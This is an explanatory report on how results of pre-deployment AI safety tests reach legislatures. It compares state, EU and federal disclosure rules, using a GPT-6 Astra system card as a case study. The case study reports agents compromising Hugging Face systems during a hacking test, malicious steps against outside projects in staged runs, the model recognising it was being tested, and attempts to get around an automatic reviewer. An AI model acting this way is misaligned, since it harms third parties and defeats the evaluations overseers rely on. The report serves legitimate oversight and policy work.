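# Disclosing Pre-Deployment AI Safety Evaluations to Legislatures

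## What is tested before release and how the results reach a legislature

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model before deployment, which means making the model available to people outside the developer for any purpose other than testing. Internal deployment, meaning use by the developer's own staff and systems, often starts earlier. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a computer system. Others examine how it behaves when it works alone, or whether its safeguards hold against people who try to get past them. The tests that matter most to lawmakers are those of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Several laws define these models by the amount of computation used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations.

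Developers usually report the results in a system card (or model card), a public document on a model's tests and safeguards. Disclosures are seldom addressed to a legislature. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains the Californian and European rules to staff at AI companies. Developers post the filings it describes on their own websites or send them to California's Office of Emergency Services or the European AI Office, and none goes to a parliament or a state legislature. Legislators therefore mostly rely on public documents or wait for an executive agency to tell them more.

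### One model, from training to system card

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a useful case because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers every stage and includes outside testers' findings that are in tension with the company's own.

Testing follows a safety framework, the developer's written policy on which risks it tests for, which results trigger which safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. For each, it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, according to the excerpts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of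 twelve such frameworks by the nonprofit evaluator METR.

Astra approached the Critical level while OpenAI was still developing it, so the first decision was whether to allow internal use, and under what conditions. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored every session in which it used tools, and required it to pass alignment tests (tests of whether it keeps to what people intend) before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, also explains that the company had paused some frontier training for two weeks because its agents, while taking a hacking test, had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

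Developers compare a model's scores on capability tests with a threshold. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out, so the results depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and prompting that testers use to get the model's best performance. OpenAI tried several elicitation methods on Astra and still calls its results a lower bound on what the model can do.

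Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. OpenAI doubted the score because the flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used another that it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and also had Astra attack a real browser and operating system while staff experts watched without helping. The browser attack succeeded after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to that release. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so.

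Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra, reported less clear-cut results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on attacks against hardened systems. The two testers used different targets, and OpenAI is withholding the product names to protect systems that may still lack a fix, so a reader of the card cannot tell whether the testers disagree about what the model can do or only about what counts as "hardened".

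In biology, whether a model exceeds a threshold can depend on how refusals are scored. Astra scored 63.33% on OpenAI's 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the 80% threshold, but it had refused many of them. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90.00%. Scored this way, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds for High, and OpenAI treats it as High as a precaution. Astra did not exceed the threshold on any of the four tests for Critical, but OpenAI based the thresholds for the three newest tests largely on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In self-improvement, Astra stayed below High.

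Tests of behaviour measure how often a model misbehaves under staged conditions, and a rate of zero in one setting is weak evidence of how the model will behave in another. OpenAI placed a tempting but forbidden target beside very hard hacking tasks; GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, ran simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra took malicious steps, such as attacking outside open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

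The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, a private evaluator that had three days with Astra, found that the model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it measured were not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

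Readers of safeguard test results need to know which version of the model the testers used. Pre-mitigation results come from a model without the safeguards planned for release, and post-mitigation results come from a model with them. For its most sensitive biology tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse. Its test of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help) falls between the two, because Astra had its refusal training but not the separate classifiers that block harmful exchanges in the product. Astra refused 91.5% of the jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private firms attacked the model with all its safeguards in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found that the safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse,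 up from 66.2%, but let through 95.3% of harmless ones, down from 99%.

Irregular, AISI, Apollo and SecureBio are external evaluators, meaning public or private testers outside the developer. They are independent, but the developer controls their access. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio had four business days with Astra before release, but the standard it uses to report its working conditions states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more.

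OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on the release, and the company's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient. Both drew on an internal Safeguards Report. The card includes only a summary of that report, without details that might help an attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens with the company's view of the model's risk, which relies on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers the reader to a separate Risk Report of August 2026. Anthropic removed parts of that report before publishing it. The usual grounds for such redactions are security, trade secrecy or legal constraints.

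The figures in a card can change after publication. OpenAI amended the Astra card on three dates within four weeks of publishing it. It corrected health scores that came from a misconfigured test, added caveats to its claims about alignment, and reran updated versions of several behaviour tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate on one of these tests, which measures attempts to get around an automatic reviewer, rose from 5% to 7.3%. An aide who quotes a card should note the version's date.

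### What a legislature wants from the results

A customer who wants to know whether a product will work safely in one setting can use the parts of the Astra card on factual errors, refusals of legitimate work, or prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file take over the model. In tests by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts per scenario had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator uses the results to check whether a developer kept a rule. Under California's SB 53, for example, the regulator compares them with the developer's own published framework because, as Kodama and Chen explain, a large developer that breaks its framework risks a fine of up to one million dollars per violation.

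Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) list pre-deployment testing among the areas where information is lacking in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. They favour disclosure partly because it would give future policymakers better evidence, and they want it independently checked ("trust but verify"). Legislators who must decide which models a statute should cover, or whether voluntary practice is good enough, need results that they can compare between companies and from year to year. System cards are poorly suited to such comparisons. OpenAI warns that scores in its earlier cards are generally not comparable with those for Astra because graders, data and policies have changed. It has also retired two older hacking tests that were no longer informative because recent models scored too high on them.

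Legislators would also like a forecast of what a model will do in the world, but evaluators cannot promise one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalize results beyond the specific settings of a test. He still saw some value in the results, and thought there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal.

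To oversee agencies and set budgets, legislators need facts about the testing more than facts about the model. AISI, which had limited time with Astra, did not complete one group of tests. A parliamentary committee would want to know whether the developer gave access too late or the institute had too few people, because a new legal power might fix late access, while a staff shortage could be fixed only with money. OpenAI estimated that one measured part of its automated search for jailbreaks took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. This gives a budget committee some idea of the scale that a public tester would have to match.

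A committee questioning a company shifts its interest to who knew of a result, when they knew, and what they did about it. Tables of scores provide little of this information.

### Four routes to a legislature

Legislators and their staff most commonly get test results from the developer's public reports. The developer chooses what to include, within whatever the law prescribes. A statute may require it to publish a transparency report on each new model, and a system card may serve as one. Anyone can check such a report for omissions. Groups that rate companies do this with indicators, which are items they score by a stated rule, such as whether the report names the model version the testers used. The results are much harder to check, because system cards can give little detail about methods, and the evaluators who spoke to NPR said that no standard governs what reports in the field must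 include. The best independent check is an external evaluator's own publication. SecureBio disclosed its four-day testing period this way, while OpenAI's account of SecureBio's work omits it.

On the second route, an executive agency receives the results and passes on a summary. The developer decides what goes into its filing, and the agency decides what to tell the legislature. In California, for instance, large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A lawmaker who relied on the office for this material would get a summary of those summaries. The agency can check a filing if it has legal powers or, like AISI, its own testers. The legislature can check the agency by questioning its officials or asking for the filings.

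In a closed briefing, a company or agency presents information to legislators or their staff without releasing the briefing to the public. The presenter chooses what to include. Some briefings are classified, as those of April 2026 were. Attendees may learn things a card omits, such as which products a model broke into, and unlike readers of a card, they can ask follow-up questions. But legislators may not be free to discuss the claims with an outside expert afterwards, so how well the claims are checked depends on who attends.

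The legislature sets the agenda only when it sends a letter, holds a hearing or issues a subpoena. Even then, the company drafts the reply to a letter and prepares its own witnesses. A subpoena can also cover documents that the company wrote for its own use before any politician asked, such as an internal safeguards report, but the committee has to know that a document exists before it can demand it. The committee can compare the company's answers with the public card and call external evaluators as witnesses. Those evaluators may have reasons to be tactful. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies.

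### From voluntary pledges to legal duties

Disclosure of this kind began with voluntary pledges. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made commitments to the White House that included security testing before release, partly by independent experts, and public reports on what their models could and could not do. The first safety framework followed in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish their own frameworks and to share details too sensitive for publication with trusted parties such as their home governments. Neither set of pledges named legislatures as recipients.

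By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, and only seven addressed how to bring out a model's full abilities in a test. Bommasani and colleagues surveyed the industry in June 2025 and found that it had not yet settled on norms for transparency.

Legal duties have since replaced some voluntary commitments. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, the European Union's Code of Practice has applied since August 2025 to the companies that signed it, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027. Companies are still making voluntary pledges, as they did in 2023. NPR reports that in late September 2026, executives of six companies signed a document at the White House promising, among other things, to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

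## What the laws in force require, and who receives it

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all require developers of frontier models to report on their evaluations, but none requires anyone to send a legislature the results for a particular model. State legislators will get yearly reports that deal mainly with accidents, and members of the European Parliament have to read public summaries or question the European Commission. The EU's rules have applied since August 2025 and California's SB 53 since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois' audit requirement starts a year later.

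### Establishing a developer's duties from the text

The numbered sections of a statute are a safer source than a summary, even an official one. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) opens with a digest by the Legislative Counsel, the office that drafts for the state's lawmakers. The digest omits the transparency report, the main means of disclosing evaluation results, and in one place has "internet use" where the statute has "internal use".

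The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 is out of date. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) repeals that article and substitutes a new one. The governor signed the bill on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

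The three state laws share most of their definitions. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers have to report on their risk assessments. Smaller ones must publish a short notice with their contact details, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses and any restrictions. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore release a frontier model without having to publish any test results.

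A developer must report when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Outside testing and internal use do not trigger this duty, though large developers report internal use separately to a state agency. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they have a good deal of control over which updates need a report.

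The reports also need only cover catastrophic risk, which all three laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Tests for factual errors and most tests for prompt injection fall outside this definition, so a legislator mainly interested in consumer protection cannot count on finding them in the statutory report.

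From 2027, an aide will be able to find out more quickly which companies accept that they are large frontier developers. New York and Illinois require these companies to file a statement of their ownership and contact points before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the state agencies must publish a list of those that have filed. SB 53 does not require such a list.

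The European threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations. Kodama and Chen explain that the AI Act's safety duties apply to every company that has used this much computation to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, grants a waiver. The Act has no revenue test. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out one way for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show the Commission by other means that it complies. The Code covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

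The state columns in the table below follow AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), New York's Senate Bill 8828 and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The European column combines the Code with the AI Act, whose Article 101 sets the fine.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
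| **Trigger** | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model above 10^26 operations | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As in California | Placing a model above 10^25 operations on the EU market |
| **Developers that must report on evaluations** | Those with annual revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | All above the threshold, unless the AI Office grants a waiver; the Code applies to signatories |
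| **Required content on evaluations** | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party involvement and other steps under the framework | As in California | As in California, in machine-readable form; also a yearly audit of compliance | All results relevant to systemic risk, with methods, scoring, elicitation, sample outputs and available external reports |
| **Deadline** | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment; audit report within 30 days of receiving it | Before the model goes on the market; with an interim report, up to 15 business days' grace |
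| **Recipient** | The public, through the developer's website; internal-use summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services | The public; internal-use summaries go to an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; internal-use summaries go to the state emergency agency, which also gets the redacted audit report, as does the Attorney General | The AI Office; the public gets a shortened version where needed to address systemic risk |
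| **Redaction** | Allowed for trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance; the developer must describe and justify it | As in California | As in California; the auditor sees the unredacted text | None in the AI Office's copy; allowed in the public version for security and commercial secrets |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | As in New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

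It is unclear when the transparency report duty begins in Illinois. The Act gives no separate date for it, so on its face the duty begins on 1 January 2027 with the rest of the Act. But large developers must summarise assessments made under a safety framework, and the Act does not require a framework until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the state disclosure requirement and the whistleblower rules as the duties that begin in 2027. The uncertainty will matter little for a company that already publishes the same report under California law.

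### How much a developer has to reveal about its tests

The state laws require a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card containing these summaries is enough. None of the three statutes defines "summary" or requires the developer to identify the model version, describe the elicitation, or separate pre-mitigation from post-mitigation results.

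The biology tests on GPT-6 Astra show how much such a summary could leave out. On one test, whether the model exceeded the threshold depended on how refusals were scored, and OpenAI published both scores. A statement saying only that the company had tested the model and was treating it as High would arguably have met California's requirement, but readers would not have known that the scoring mattered.

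A Model Report under the European Code must go much further and include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. The developer must explain how it ran and scored each test and how it elicited the model's capabilities. It must compare scores across model versions and test settings and, where possible, with human performance. It must also report the risk with safeguards in place alongside the risk from the fully elicited model. For each relevant evaluation, it must supply at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples let a regulator check the developer's interpretation against the model's output.

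Signatories must also justify their decision to go ahead in the Model Report. They must explain why the risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin they allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions could be particularly useful to a legislator, because they identify in advance the changes that should prompt a fresh look at the model. Signatories must also describe any further development they plan over the next six months.

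Under the Code, the Model Report must describe the access and resources that the developer gave external evaluators, which a system card can omit. Alternatively, the developer can arrange for the evaluators to give the AI Office this information directly. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code recommends at least 20 business days of access, so an official with the Model Report could see how far a period like SecureBio's four days with Astra fell short. The developer must also include any available reports from these evaluators, within the limits of existing confidentiality agreements.

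The state laws and the Code differ on whether a bad result can stop a release. Signatories to the Code agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, although they set the criteria themselves. SB 53 and its counterparts set no such general condition. A large developer must follow its own framework, so a bad result blocks deployment only if the framework provides for it.

The state laws also leave the unredacted text with the developer, which must keep it for five years. A developer that redacts material must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction permits. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services or the Legislature a right to inspect the unredacted text.

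From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The audit report must cover whether the developer substantially complied with the law, any material deviations, the quality of the developer's internal controls, the audit methods, and the information the auditor reviewed.

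State officials may not see everything the auditor sees. The Illinois General Assembly gave the emergency agency and the Attorney General access to the audit report "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from the state's Freedom of Information Act. This suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain one in some cases, though they did not specify how.

### What the legislature itself receives

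California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report for the Legislature from 1 January 2027. The law limits the report to anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. The report does not have to include any evaluation results, and few are likely to appear because of how the law defines an incident.

An incident counts if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, or if someone is injured or killed because a developer loses control of a model or an intruder gains access to its weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves). It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs during an evaluation designed to provoke it. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face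 would seem to count only if it had injured someone, caused losses above a billion dollars, or involved the agents deceiving OpenAI in this way. The yearly report available to legislators could therefore omit a serious failure in testing.

The office and the Attorney General may also send the Legislature individual incident reports and whistleblower reports, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. The clause that allows this does not mention the summaries of risk from internal use, which are the closest thing to evaluation results that the office regularly receives. SB 53 also exempts these summaries from the state's public records law and requires the office to restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. A committee could still request the summaries under its general powers, but the office would have grounds to resist.

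Two other yearly reports go to California's lawmakers from 2027. The Attorney General must give them an anonymised account of whistleblower reports. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions affect which companies the law covers, but SB 53 does not require the department to use any developer's test results in making its recommendations.

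New York's yearly report, which starts on 1 January 2028, could give legislators more information. It must contain aggregated incident data, any information the responsible office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the law the office recommends. The relevant information could include evaluation results, provided that publishing them would not compromise trade secrets or security. The report goes to the governor, the party leaders in both houses, and the chairs and ranking members of the Senate's internet and technology committee and the Assembly's science and technology committee. Those committee members are well placed to tell the office beforehand which results they would find useful.

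The New York office may also pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities". The New York State Senate bill does not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether a legislative committee qualifies. The bill also allows the office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. The office could use this power to ask developers for more detail about evaluations without a new statute, which California's office cannot do under SB 53.

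Illinois has adopted similar wording for its yearly report, which goes to the General Assembly and the governor by 1 January 2029. The emergency agency and the Attorney General may send the General Assembly individual incident reports before then. They do not have to send it the audit reports, but each developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary on its website. Illinois legislators will probably learn more from these public copies than from anything the agency has to deliver, and the copies will appear earlier.

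A yearly cycle is slow when a developer may release several models in a year, but legislators do not have to wait for it. They can read each transparency report on the day of release, and they can hear from employees. SB 53's whistleblower section protects staff who report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to the Legislature. Another part of California's Labor Code, which Kodama and Chen quote, protects employees who testify before a public body holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of the law. An engineer worried about a dangerous but lawful decision therefore appears to have weaker protection before a committee than one with evidence of a violation.

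In the European Union, signatories to the Code send the Model Report to the AI Office, and the Code does not provide for sending a copy to the European Parliament. Members can read the shortened public version if the developer publishes one, but to learn what else the report contains, they have to ask the Commission. The Commission must answer parliamentary questions, but Article 78 of the AI Act also requires it to protect confidential information, including trade secrets, so it may answer in general terms.

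The Parliament has a working group on the AI Act. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, the group's members called on all providers to sign and implement the Code in full, and its co-chairs emphasised the importance of enforcement. The group could question the AI Office about the Model Reports as a whole, for example about how often developers submit them late or give external evaluators less than the recommended time. The Commission could answer such questions more easily because the answers need not expose any company's secrets.

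The EU therefore has the most detailed reports on evaluations but no routine way for its legislature to see them. In the American states, legislators can see the main reports as soon as the public does, but the law guarantees much less detail.

### The case against self-reporting, and the reply

SB 53 can be criticized for setting no standard for a sufficient report and requiring no independent check. The statute's own findings give some support to the first criticism. California's lawmakers declared that the government and the public need "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the sections that follow prescribe no format or minimum level of detail. They encourage but do not require developers to match industry best practice, so two companies could meet the requirement with reports that a legislator could not compare.

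A large developer must describe its approach to third-party assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. On a plain reading, it could report that none took part and still comply. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this reliance on companies' own accounts with the audits in Illinois, which are meant to show whether a company's processes work as intended. New York's legislators also considered an auditor but dropped the idea before passing the RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

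Supporters of SB 53 can reply that disclosure comes first because lawmakers do not yet know enough to write good testing rules. Bommasani and colleagues made a similar argument in their report for California's governor, and the Legislature's findings cite the value of a "robust and transparent evidence environment". The findings also acknowledge that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may need legislation later. Caution also has a practical basis, since a statute that had required the two hacking tests OpenAI has since retired would now produce useless numbers.

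This reply is a convincing reason to keep particular tests out of a statute, but a weaker one for not requiring basic facts about the testing. A rule that developers must identify the model version, the scoring method and the time external evaluators had would not become obsolete with each new model. Without these facts, later legislators will find it hard to use the evidence that SB 53 is supposed to build up. The Code of Practice shows that a rule can call for these details without prescribing a fixed set of tests, although under the Code they go to a regulator with the staff and legal powers to follow them up.

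The Illinois audits will not address every weakness in self-reporting. The auditor checks compliance with the Act, which largely means compliance with the developer's own framework. A company with lenient thresholds could pass easily, and the Act does not require the auditor to repeat any tests. But the Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit covers this prohibition. A thorough auditor would therefore have to compare the published summary with the results behind it. That comparison would be more useful to a legislature than a general certificate of compliance, and the published description of the audit's methods should show whether the auditor made it.

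Illinois's law may affect what legislators in other states can read. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect set a national compliance standard, because developers operate their models in all three. If companies write one report for every state, California's lawmakers will be able to use the machine-readable summaries that only Illinois requires and read the published audits. They could then judge from experience whether their own audit requirement would be worth the cost. The Daily Herald reported that Governor JB Pritzker, who signed the Illinois Act, presented it as a response to the unwillingness of Congress and the president to pass something similar.

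### Resolving a dispute over compliance

Only a state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalties for defective reports and violated frameworks. A watchdog or legislator who believes a developer has broken one of the state laws can complain publicly or write to the Attorney General. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their Acts. California has no equally explicit bar, and it lets employees sue over retaliation. In all three states, these penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to publish its short notice would break the law, but the statutes set no fine for this.

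Under SB 53, a developer accused of making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The law provides no such defence for a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, so the outcome of a dispute could depend on which violation is alleged. A complainant with evidence of both would do well to compare the commitments in the framework with what the company did, and to treat the company's public claims as a separate issue.

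This comparison can be difficult because the developer also wrote the framework. For example, OpenAI's definition of Critical uses the word "hardened". If the company had read that word more narrowly when it classified Astra, and required fewer safeguards, an Attorney General would have had to prove that the narrow reading was wrong. Vague wording in a framework makes the legal duty harder to enforce, and a committee could usefully ask about it before a dispute arises.

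A large developer may revise its framework at any time but must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. Anyone investigating a past release needs the version that applied on the release date. SB 53 does not require the developer to keep old versions online, so committee staff should save a copy of the framework along with each system card.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to a model or order a recall, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Companies that have not signed the Code may receive more of these requests, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply. Under the laws described here, no American state agency has these powers to test a developer's claims.

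SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could also narrow California's enforcement powers by passing a bill such as the FRONTIER Act with a preemption clause.

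## Federal testing in the United States and the bills before Congress

No federal law yet requires a developer to test a frontier model before release or to tell Congress the results. The federal government tests some models, but companies take part voluntarily and the administration keeps the terms confidential. Several bills would make testing or outside assessment compulsory, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026. The bills differ most on who examines a model and who can stop its release. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would make developers publish their results, but the yearly report to Congress under the bill would cover safety incidents, not evaluations.

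### Voluntary testing under the June order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The aim is to make the models more secure. Trump had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The White House finished a framework for the tests by the beginning of August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published the framework or said when it might. Neither the administration nor the companies have to release the results of a review or say whether a company took part.

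A member of Congress who reads only public sources depends on what a company chooses to mention. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that his company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". This confirms that a review took place, but a committee would also want to know how long the government had the model and what reviewers found.

The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a company that allowed only two days would apparently still comply. A company that allowed the full 30 days, or about 21 business days, would just meet the 20 business days that the European Code of Practice recommends for external evaluators.

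It is also uncertain how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress and describes one, which would require government approval before a release, as in effect formalising the administration's current approach. If companies already wait for informal government approval, the unpublished results influence which models are released, and Congress has no regular way to learn how.

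The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and the two sides reached an agreement in September. The administration has since declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The refusal came in a letter from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

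Security is a reasonable ground for withholding part of such a framework. A precise description of the attacks testers try could help a hostile user, or help a company prepare its model for the test. Security is a much weaker reason to withhold the names of participating companies, the length of each review and the broad types of risk covered. The UK AI Security Institute's findings on Astra, which appear in OpenAI's system card, include the number of runs and the effect of clearer instructions without giving an attacker anything obvious to use. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to publish the framework. The group's Tim Harper told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

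Congress is in a stronger position than the nonprofit. FOIA's exemptions limit what the public can obtain, but the Act expressly does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. The administration could still resist a committee's request on other grounds, such as executive privilege.

### The testing centre and the White House accord

The Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although some bills and commentators still use the old name. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by PBS News, raised doubts about the centre's independence. The Associated Press's sources said that officials at the centre, an independent division of the department, had recently been asked to report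 informally to a White House office.

Officials of a Commerce Department body testify before committees and defend its budget every year, while presidents of both parties have resisted sending White House advisers to testify. If the centre's staff pass their findings informally to the White House, a committee may find it harder to establish who saw a worrying result and what they did with it. The AP story does not show that anyone changed a finding, but a committee that hears from the centre should still ask who reviewed its conclusions before they reached Congress.

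The administration has also turned to private auditors. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, another Associated Press story, reports that the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI (Super Intelligence) Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

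If companies meet the deadline, federal policy will have put auditors in place a year before the Illinois audit requirement begins. But Illinois law specifies what an audit report must contain and requires the developer to publish a redacted copy. The federal accord is voluntary, so a committee that wants an auditor's findings will have to ask for them. In January, it could start by asking for each auditor's name and contract terms, especially whether the auditor is allowed to see unpublished test results and discuss them with Congress.

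### What section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would disclose

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces it to their broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites lawyers at DLA Piper who think the draft drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act also closely follows California's SB 53.

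As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. The lowest tier, frontier developers, is defined much as in the state laws. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The state laws set only a revenue threshold for large developers, and it is much higher than $50 million, so the bill would cover some heavily funded start-ups that those laws largely exempt.

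Large developers would have to publish a safety framework within a year of the bill's enactment, and an outside auditor would check each year whether they had followed it. As in Illinois, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

Developers would disclose evaluation results mainly through the transparency report in section 4(d). As under SB 53, a developer would have to publish the report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and include the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent of third-party involvement. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set the criteria for a substantial modification, which the state laws leave largely to developers.

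As under the state laws, a smaller developer could comply without publishing any test results, because the part of the report about evaluations depends on the safety framework, which only large developers must have.

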